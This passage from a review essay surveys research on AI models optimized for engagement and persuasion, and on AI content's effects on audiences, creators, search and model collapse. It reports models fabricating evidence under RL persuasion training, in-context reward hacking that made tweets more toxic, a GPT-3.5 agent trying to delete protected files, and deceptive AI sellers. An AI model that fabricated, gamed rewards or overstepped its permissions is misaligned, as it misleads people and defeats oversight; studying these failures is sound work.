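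In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used Reddit votes, which are real engagement. They trained a reward model on about 400,000 comments to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as high as the comment it replied to. It was right 71% of the time. They then used it to train six language models in two ways, on Reddit conversations and on ordinary chatbot conversations.

All six models became less truthful when they trained on ordinary conversations. When they trained on Reddit conversations, three got worse and three, all from the Pythia family, scored better, which contradicts the abstract's claim that factual accuracy fell "across all conditions". Two of the Pythia models finished with almost identical scores, −5.435 and −5.436, although one is about 14 times as large as the other. This suggests that something odd happened to their answers, not that both had learned the truth.

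Toxicity, by contrast, fell in five of the six models trained on ordinary conversations and in three of the six trained on Reddit. Reddit's voters may reward confident falsehoods more than insults, so training for approval won't necessarily make a model worse in every way.

Scott and Roberts blame the votes for the loss of truthfulness, since it appeared even in models that never saw Reddit conversations. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that truthfulness also falls when models learn to imitate text from Reddit or from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with no reward for votes. Such imitation could explain the losses in the models trained on Reddit conversations. It doesn't explain the losses in the other models, which still need to be compared with models trained the same way but with an unrelated reward.

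### More pressure, more fabrication

El and Zou trained their models briefly on the winners of a single round of contests. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applied much more training pressure and got a much clearer result. Its models played prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. Over three rounds of argument, the prosecutor tried to convince a juror, played by another AI, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor was rewarded for how much the juror's stated probability of guilt rose, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

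In the trials held back for testing, the smaller of the two main models, with 4 billion parameters, at first raised a stubborn juror's estimate by an average of 0.49. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the average increase was 0.86, and the model's fabrications had risen from about one per trial to more than six. One case involved a man accused of a murder committed during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804. The researchers classified as fabricated a claim that no one had reported seeing a phantom that night.

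The habit carried over to settings the models had not trained in, including selling houses and giving nutrition advice. It was also stronger against a juror who started at 10% than one who started at 50%. An audience that is hard to persuade may therefore encourage more fabrication than one that is easily pleased.

When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular claims were true according to the evidence, the models accepted some of their own fabrications, so not all of these were lies. The models judged claims less accurately as training went on, and less accurately still when asked in the middle of a trial. Fabrication, pressuring the juror and logical argument were all associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training strengthened any tactic that shifted belief.

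The main weakness is that the same AI model acted as the juror and identified the fabrications, so its blind spots could have affected both the rewards and the results. A human jury would probably also object to some of the invented evidence.

### When the model never changes

A language model can drift in a similar way without any training. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes this effect. Reward hacking means raising a score in ways its designers did not want, and "in-context" means the change comes from what the model has just read, while its parameters stay the same. In the best-known experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly wrote a tweet, saw how much engagement its tweets were getting and tried to get more. The tweets became more toxic, although nobody had asked for that. In another experiment, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to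 delete protected files to finish a task.

In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the tweet experiment on four models and checked whether toxicity tended to rise from round to round for each topic. If toxicity changed at random, it would tend to rise for about half of the topics.

| Model | Topics with rising toxicity | With the researchers' remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% |
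| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 52.6% |

The upward trend was statistically significant in all four models, though weakest in GPT-3.5. These percentages measure how often toxicity rose, not by how much, and a tweet can become slightly ruder and remain harmless. GPT-3.5 produced the engagement scores, so the experiment measures engagement only as one old AI model scores it. All four models are also well behind current ones.

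Wan and colleagues added competition by showing every agent the most engaging tweet from the previous round. Toxicity then rose for 68.9% of topics with GPT-4 and 50.0% with GPT-3.5, slightly less often than without competition. Competition didn't cause the rise in toxicity here, though it may still do harm in other settings.

Toxic posts don't always get more engagement. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network of AI agents. Accounts that posted toxic material got somewhat more engagement overall, but 80% of them did slightly better with their non-toxic posts. The other 20% did far better with their toxic posts. An agent that learns from its own results might therefore become more or less toxic, depending on which group it falls into.

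Newer models that compete for sales can also deceive without any engagement training or repeated rewriting. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), competing AI sellers sent one another 2,583 emails, and a classifier judged 12.6% of them misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. More capable models were no more honest. Some of the dishonesty in a model trained for engagement may therefore predate that training, which is another reason to compare the model with its untrained version.

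### Remedies that work and remedies that don't

Telling the model to be honest is the easiest remedy, but it works badly. El and Zou's models already had such instructions. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, told AI merchants to be truthful and then had them compete for sales. Depending on the model, 63% to 80% of listings still contained made-up product features. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors a full list of forbidden tactics, which helped a little at first. As training continued, the models went back to using those tactics, even when they noted in their written reasoning that the tactics were forbidden.

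Teaching a model to recognize fabrications didn't help much either. Wei and colleagues trained their models to spot false evidence almost perfectly, but the models used about as many forbidden tactics as before. The reward had not changed, so the models could still earn more of it by inventing evidence.

Changing the reward was much more effective. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic in a trial. To be worth making, a fabrication then had to raise the juror's estimate by more than 0.3, out of a possible 0.9 for a juror who started at 0.1. The penalty cut forbidden tactics by more than half, and by 60% to 72% in models that had first learned from honest arguments written by GPT-5.4 mini. The models still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty.

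The penalty reduced coercive language more than it reduced falsehoods, possibly because it counts each kind of tactic only once per trial. A prosecutor who has invented one piece of evidence can therefore invent more without further penalty. Penalizing each fabrication would remove that loophole.

This approach requires somebody to know which claims are false. The judge in the Old Bailey experiment had a complete list of the evidence, but a platform rarely has anything like it. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that uses only customer complaints:

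reputation lost = *c* × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. A seller with a complaint rate below 7.5% loses nothing, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c*, while one with no reputation loses 0.10*c*. The penalty is harsher on trusted sellers because the researchers assume buyers scrutinize them less, so each complaint represents more deception.

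In simulations, the merchants fabricated much less once doing so reduced their sales, but only if they were prompted to reflect on their behavior whenever their rating fell. Just telling them the rule did not make them correct themselves in the same way. The method suits product claims better than news, because a customer will find out if a "waterproof" jacket leaks, while someone who reads that a bomb killed 80 people instead of 78 has no reason to complain.

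Wan and colleagues propose a remedy for models that learn only from context. The model lists safety rules before it starts, then writes several drafts, combines the best and rewrites the worst. Another model picks the final version or rejects them all. Some of the gains in the table are to be expected, because software that scores toxicity helps select the drafts. A simple prompt to put safety first did better than the full method on GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, but much worse on GPT-4 and Llama. The full method also needs many model calls. In a related test with agents using software tools, the recommended setting needed about 24 per task instead of five.

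*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) argues more hopefully that optimizing for engagement need not produce clickbait. One control in its method makes a headline more appealing and another suppresses clickbait, and the rewritten headlines stayed closer to the articles when both were on. But the paper leaves tests with human judges and real clicks to future work. If clickbait headlines drew more clicks than the honest ones, a publisher paid by the click would have a reason to turn down the control that suppresses clickbait.

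One small system combines real engagement data with checks on accuracy. Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini (2026), in *An AI Factory for Technology Education*, describe software that writes guides to AI tools, measures how people respond to posts promoting the guides and rewrites its own rules in response. A style of opening that got 1.83 times the usual engagement became the default. However, popular videos and forum posts can influence only the topic and tone. Every factual claim must come from official documentation, and a person approves the outline and the finished guide.

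The system published 26 guides in five months and took about an hour and a half of a person's time per week. At that pace, a person can read every guide, but the operator of a channel with 46 new videos a day can't review them all. Hernandez and colleagues also point out that engagement shows demand for a guide, not whether anyone learned from it.

### Which real systems the experiments resemble

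AdLlama is the closest match to El and Zou's sales task, since both involve training a language model to write short advertisements that people prefer. But Meta trained on real clicks, and advertisers chose which texts to run. El and Zou's experiments are a good reason to check a model like AdLlama for invented claims, but they can't show that it makes any, particularly as the sales results were so weak.

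The Old Bailey experiment may be more relevant to Kuaishou, which trains its system repeatedly. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that penalizing unsupported product claims would make them less common but also reduce sales somewhat.

Who rates a model's replies may matter as much as whether ratings are used in training. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o learned partly from users' ratings of replies to their own messages. Reddit users mostly vote on replies to other people, and they may have less patience with flattery. In Scott and Roberts's experiment, the two Falcon models became less sycophantic after training on votes, but the Llama model became more so.

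Pan and colleagues' tweet writer resembles a social media account that software runs without supervision. AI Forensics described such accounts as possible but did not observe any on TikTok. Meta's tool for generating new ads from successful ones may work similarly.

The experiments are much less relevant to the image spam on Facebook or Brown Brothers Media's websites, where people read the numbers and decided what to make next. A person who copies a successful fake does so knowingly or carelessly, and changing the model's training would not stop them. Michael Smith's songs had no audience to please. All the experiments used text, so they provide no direct evidence of how training for watch time would affect a model that makes videos, and none simulated an audience of toddlers.

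## Effects on audiences, human creators and the web

Experiments with simulated audiences can show what a model learns from engagement, but not whether real people want what they engage with. A study of Twitter comes closer, because the researchers collected the posts that the platform's software had picked for each user and asked the user about them.

### Do people want what they engage with?

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's software ranked tweets by predicted engagement. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the software chose for each person, before the person could see them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order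 and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from people's choices about whom to follow.

Participants rated tweets ranked by engagement slightly higher than recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet would be rated higher than a recent one about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, the ranked ones scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, so they would be rated higher only about 45% of the time. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. An engineer who looked only at time spent would have missed that users wanted the ranked political tweets less.

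Anger may be part of the explanation. Participants judged the people who wrote the ranked political tweets to be 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those who wrote the recent ones. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents and left readers with a slightly worse opinion of those opponents. This effect on readers' opinions may not last, since an earlier experiment that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months found no significant change in how they felt about political opponents.

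Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, and a platform that maximized them might give people a more one-sided feed.

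This is good evidence about one platform at one time. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, the software has changed since, and probably few of the tweets in early 2023 were AI-generated.

The overall result also gives some support to the view that critics exaggerate the problem of AI slop. Engagement ranking did badly on politics, but the most-viewed AI accounts in AI Forensics' TikTok study mostly showed toddlers, animals and cartoons. Someone who watches an AI-generated cat melodrama to the end may enjoy it, and at worst has lost a minute. Researchers could find out by asking viewers of such videos the same question that the Twitter users answered.

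Most AI content reaches very few people. JoJoFunland's videos averaged 400 views, and real people listening to AI tracks account for well under 1% of streams on Deezer. A video that nobody watches can't mislead anyone, but it still takes up moderators' time and makes other people's work harder to find.

### Is AI-written falsehood more convincing?

Several experiments have tested whether it matters to readers who wrote a text, and so far it has mattered very little. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes a test in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author.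 Of those who received a label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they would share it.

Studies of fake news have found similar results. Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, asked 1,601 people in Spain and the UK to rate three false articles about gender, climate change or COVID-19. Their trust varied with the topic and with their own age, gender and politics, but not significantly with whether a person or ChatGPT had written the article. The experiment took place in June 2023, so it shows that a much weaker ChatGPT than today's could already write fake news that people trusted about as much as the human-written kind. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* likewise reports that misleading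 text about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI.

If AI text persuades about as well as human text, its effect on public opinion depends mostly on how much of it there is and how many people see it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that even the amount matters less than people fear. It examined all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found that half weren't deceptive. For each of the other 39, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI. Their estimate, quoted in Reason, was no more than a few hundred dollars each. They conclude that the demand for misinformation explains more than the supply does, since people who want to believe something about a politician have always been able to find it.

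*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) also concludes that people overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more in 2024. That seems right about 2024, but a database of known cases leaves out any that nobody noticed, and image and video generators have improved a great deal since.

The cost argument is also much stronger for elections than for content farms. A few hundred dollars is a trivial expense for a political campaign, which may need only one damaging clip, but most spam clips would never earn that money back. Demand may well limit how many people believe a false story about a candidate, but because supply is cheap, someone can still afford to test thousands of false stories to find the one that people want.

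### What labels do

AI labels slightly change how people see the labeled item. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which is better than the self-selected panels in most of these studies. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an AI icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. Those participants rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale. They were also less interested in learning more about the policy, but no less likely to support it and no more worried about misinformation in general.

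The label had a weaker effect on people who had just read an explanation of generative AI, although the researchers had expected a stronger one. Perhaps people who know that AI text is common find a label less alarming. If so, the effect may be smaller today than when it was measured in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

A label can also mislead people about everything around it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people from the EU and the United States judge news posts with pictures. Some claims were true and some false, and each came with either a human-made or an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels and one saw labels with some mistakes. Compared with the first group, the other two changed as follows:

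| Claim | Image | Effect of labels |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | Fewer people believed it |
| True | AI-generated | Fewer people believed it |
| False | Human-made | More people believed it |
| True | Human-made | No significant change |

Labeling AI-generated images made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. The labels helped a little with false claims that had AI images, which participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people seem to have read "AI-Generated" as "false", and the absence of a label as a sign that the claim was true.

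This is a problem for the platforms' rules, which require labels on realistic AI content but don't cover old photographs with false captions. More than half of the posts from the AI accounts that AI Forensics monitored on TikTok had no label, so a viewer who treats a missing label as proof that a video is real will mistake many of them for real ones. But the experiment tested news claims, and a picture of a log cabin contains hardly any claim. Its label can only show people that the picture is AI-generated, and some of them want to know only that.

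The evidence on whether AI labels reduce engagement is mixed. AI Forensics found no relevant correlation on TikTok, but *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two newer studies in which engagement could fall when content was labeled, and notes that this would discourage honest disclosure. Another experiment, *From AI labels to trust*, found that labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly change whether people trusted them or intended to share them.

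### Do people start to doubt real content?

A flood of convincing fakes could also make people distrust real content. Some evidence suggests that reminders of AI have this effect. In the *Echoes of Doubt* experiment, 897 Canadian adults watched videos explaining how ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, can produce either political disinformation or art. Afterward, they called more online news false but were no better at telling true stories from false ones.

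People already suspect many real pictures of being AI-generated. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults an article from The Conversation about protests in California, with either the original news agency photo or a closely matched AI image. When the photo carried no credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% for the unlabeled AI image, so people were essentially guessing. Adding the photographer's credit reduced the mistaken answers only to 42.9%. The question itself may have raised suspicion, because it asked whether the image was AI-generated and didn't allow "unsure" as an answer.

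The AI image had no statistically significant effect on sign-ups for the publication's newsletter, which ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the groups. But people who thought they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even if they had seen a real photo.

The data from Adena and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that AI images increase demand when readers don't notice them and reduce it when they do. They randomized which picture people saw, but not what people believed about it. Someone who distrusts the publication may be both quicker to suspect its pictures and less likely to want its newsletter. The supposed increase has the same problem. Among people who got the picture's origin wrong, those shown the AI image thought it was real and those shown the real photo thought it was AI, so comparing the two groups again compares trusting readers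 with suspicious ones.

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports a similar reaction when viewers suspected that pictures of floods, wildfires and hurricanes were artificial. A campaign that uses such images to get attention may therefore lose some of the support it wants.

A field experiment at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung provides the best data on what people do after AI makes them doubt what they see. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, gave 17,199 readers one of two quizzes. One asked them to spot AI-generated pictures, which was so hard that only 28% of the answers were right. The other asked where real photos had been taken, and 88% were right.

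The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations, and reduced their trust in every news source in the survey, including the Süddeutsche. Trust fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, although the abstract of Campante and colleagues' working paper gives 0.1. Yet over the next three days these readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more than the others. After five months, the share who were still subscribers was 1.1 percentage points higher, equivalent to about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues suggest that when everything becomes less reliable, people have more reason to go to the source they consider most reliable, even if they trust it slightly less.

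The effect lasted surprisingly long for a four-minute quiz, and it should be treated with some caution. Nearly all the participants already subscribed, so the result may not apply to people who get their news from TikTok. When the researchers surveyed a different group of readers in February 2026, the quiz no longer increased their concern about misinformation. Taking a hard quiz is also quite different from scrolling past AI-generated pictures for months. Still, the experiment is evidence against the prediction that awareness of AI fakes must drive people away from the news altogether.

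### What buyers pay human creators for

Human creators can lose income when fake plays of AI songs take a share of streaming royalties. Outside streaming, they may lose sales when customers choose AI work, when AI work pushes theirs down in search results, or when customers use AI to make their own pictures instead of buying them.

On CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games, films and 3D printing, one in six models is AI-generated, but these bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue, according to company figures reported in *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026). The average AI model therefore earns about an eighteenth as much as the average human-made one. In a customer survey, 20% said they had tried AI and found it not good enough, and only 4% of people who buy models for 3D printing said it works well.

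This is encouraging for people who make 3D models, but they may still have lost sales to AI. CGTrader's sales figures don't show when a game studio generates its own chairs and barrels instead of buying them. AI-generated models may also be newer or cheaper than the others, and sellers may not admit to using AI. The company says AI uploads are growing faster than AI purchases, so buyers have more and more unwanted models to search through.

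We also can't infer much from the result about platforms funded by advertising. A 3D artist who pays $40 for a model of a motorcycle will check it for flaws such as misshapen wheels, but someone watching a free video of a motorcycle may see most of it before noticing the same flaw. The platform then pays the creator for the view, whatever the viewer thought of the video.

### When tricks become cheap

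Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyze how creators respond to a platform like this. In their model, each creator makes one item and decides how much quality, *q*, and how many tricks, *g*, to put into it. Tricks are things like clickbait or needless outrage, which raise engagement but make the item worse for the viewer. In their main example,

benefit to the viewer = α + *q* − *g* / *t*

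engagement = *q* + *g*

cost to the creator = *q* + γ*g*

Here α is an item's value to the viewer if its creator makes no effort, *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and γ, which is less than 1, is the effort a trick takes relative to the same amount of quality. The platform shows the viewer the item with the highest engagement, and that item's creator receives a prize of 1. Viewers leave if an item's benefit to them is below zero.

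If all viewers have the same tolerance for engagement tricks, making the tricks cheaper raises the average quality of what they see, because viewers can leave. When tricks are free, every creator adds them until the viewer is just about to go. To add more, a creator first has to improve the item enough that the viewer will put up with them, so creators spend all their money on quality.

With two creators and with α and *t* both equal to 1, the equations give these averages:

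| System | Quality the viewer sees | Benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking, tricks free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement ranking, γ = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement ranking, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random recommendations | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, competition for the prize makes each creator spend a random amount between 0 and 1, and the bigger spender wins. The winner spends two-thirds on average, all of it on quality. Viewers gain nothing from that quality because the tricks cancel it out exactly. An example would be an excellent documentary with so many cliffhangers and false endings that it is barely worth watching.

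Random recommendations are better for viewers in this example because creators have no reason to use tricks, and even an item made with no effort is worth 1 to viewers. If such items were worthless (α at or below zero), viewers would get nothing under either system. Whether a platform's engagement ranking hurts viewers therefore depends partly on how much they value its lowest-effort content.

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did, because creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. That follows from the model, but viewers might not benefit, since in the table, making tricks easier raises quality while slightly reducing what viewers get out of the content.

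The favorable result on quality also depends on viewers being alike. When their tolerance for tricks varies widely and tricks are free, each creator can realistically aim at only one group, and the smaller potential audience gives creators less reason to invest in quality. With two creators and *N* sufficiently different groups, average quality can fall to 1/*N* or less, which is at most 0.1 for ten groups, compared with 0.67 under ranking by quality. In some such cases, ranking by engagement even produces less engagement than ranking by quality.

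The researchers looked for evidence in the tweets from Milli and colleagues' audit. If creators combine quality with tricks, as the model predicts, better tweets should also be angrier. Using likes to measure quality, they found a weak correlation of 0.13 between how many likes a tweet in the engagement feed had and how angry its author seemed. But angry tweets may get more likes because people enjoy anger, so the correlation is hardly a test of the model.

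Generative AI doesn't fit the model neatly. It makes some kinds of quality easier to produce, as well as tricks, and it lets one operator publish thousands of items instead of one. The model's most important assumption is that viewers know what an item is worth to them and leave if it isn't worth watching. If they stay regardless, creators have no reason to invest in quality, because tricks are always the easier way to raise engagement. Toddlers who can't yet work the remote control are in roughly this position, so the model gives no reason to expect quality in videos made for them.

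### Search results

Complaints that search had filled up with junk began before generative AI could have caused much of it. Janek Bevendorff and colleagues (2024) tested these complaints in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, which tracked the results for 7,392 product review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year from late 2022. They found that only a small share of product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which pay the site when a reader buys something, but that most of the search results did. Pages with more of these links tended to have simpler text. Google's updates reduced the spam somewhat, but usually only temporarily.

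The study is now mainly useful as a starting point. It covers only product reviews, which attract spammers because a single sale can earn a commission, so it can't show whether search had become worse for questions about history or medicine. The year it covers also ended before AI articles reached their peak. But it shows that search engines already had trouble with pages that people had written to rank well, and generative AI makes such pages easier to produce.

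More recent figures from Graphite suggest that Google has coped fairly well with AI-generated articles, which made up about half of new articles in Graphite's sample but only 14% of those ranking in search. The figures don't measure how well the results answer the question, and human-written results can also serve readers poorly, for example by recommending whichever mattress pays the highest commission.

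### Do later models get worse?

AI companies train their models largely on text from the web, so AI-written pages can end up in the next model's training data and make its output worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

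When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare topics tend to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about beekeeping, and a model learns from 1,000 randomly chosen sentences and reproduces their topics perfectly. The chance that none of those sentences is about beekeeping is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the model will never mention the topic, and neither will any later model that learns only from its output. If beekeeping survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. Each generation of real models also passes its own mistakes on to the next.

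This result depends heavily on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data, human and synthetic, and added each model's output to it. Their language models, trained on children's stories, then stopped deteriorating, as did models that generated images and molecules.

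They also proved the difference for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first model's error is *E*, then after *n* generations the error is

*E* × *n* if each generation's data replace the last

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if the data accumulate

After ten generations, the error is 10*E* in the first case and about 1.55*E* in the second. The second never exceeds about 1.64*E*, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total and so adds less error.

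AI text on the web probably won't make future models collapse, at least for developers who keep their older data. Content farms add pages without deleting the old web, so it is more realistic to assume that AI text accumulates alongside older text than that it replaces it. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, even though a large share of new articles is now AI-written.

A smaller problem could remain for developers that can't afford to train on everything, because human text will be a shrinking share of what they choose from. Human writing about recent events is especially hard to replace, since an archive from 2021 doesn't cover the 2026 elections. Operators also copy whatever gets clicks, so the AI text on the web isn't a random sample of what models write. Neither set of experiments selected its synthetic data by clicks, so they don't show whether a model trained on such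 pages would also learn to imitate their long, manipulative headlines. Developers could avoid this risk by filtering out AI text, which will be easier if the marks that European law now requires on generated content survive copying and pasting.
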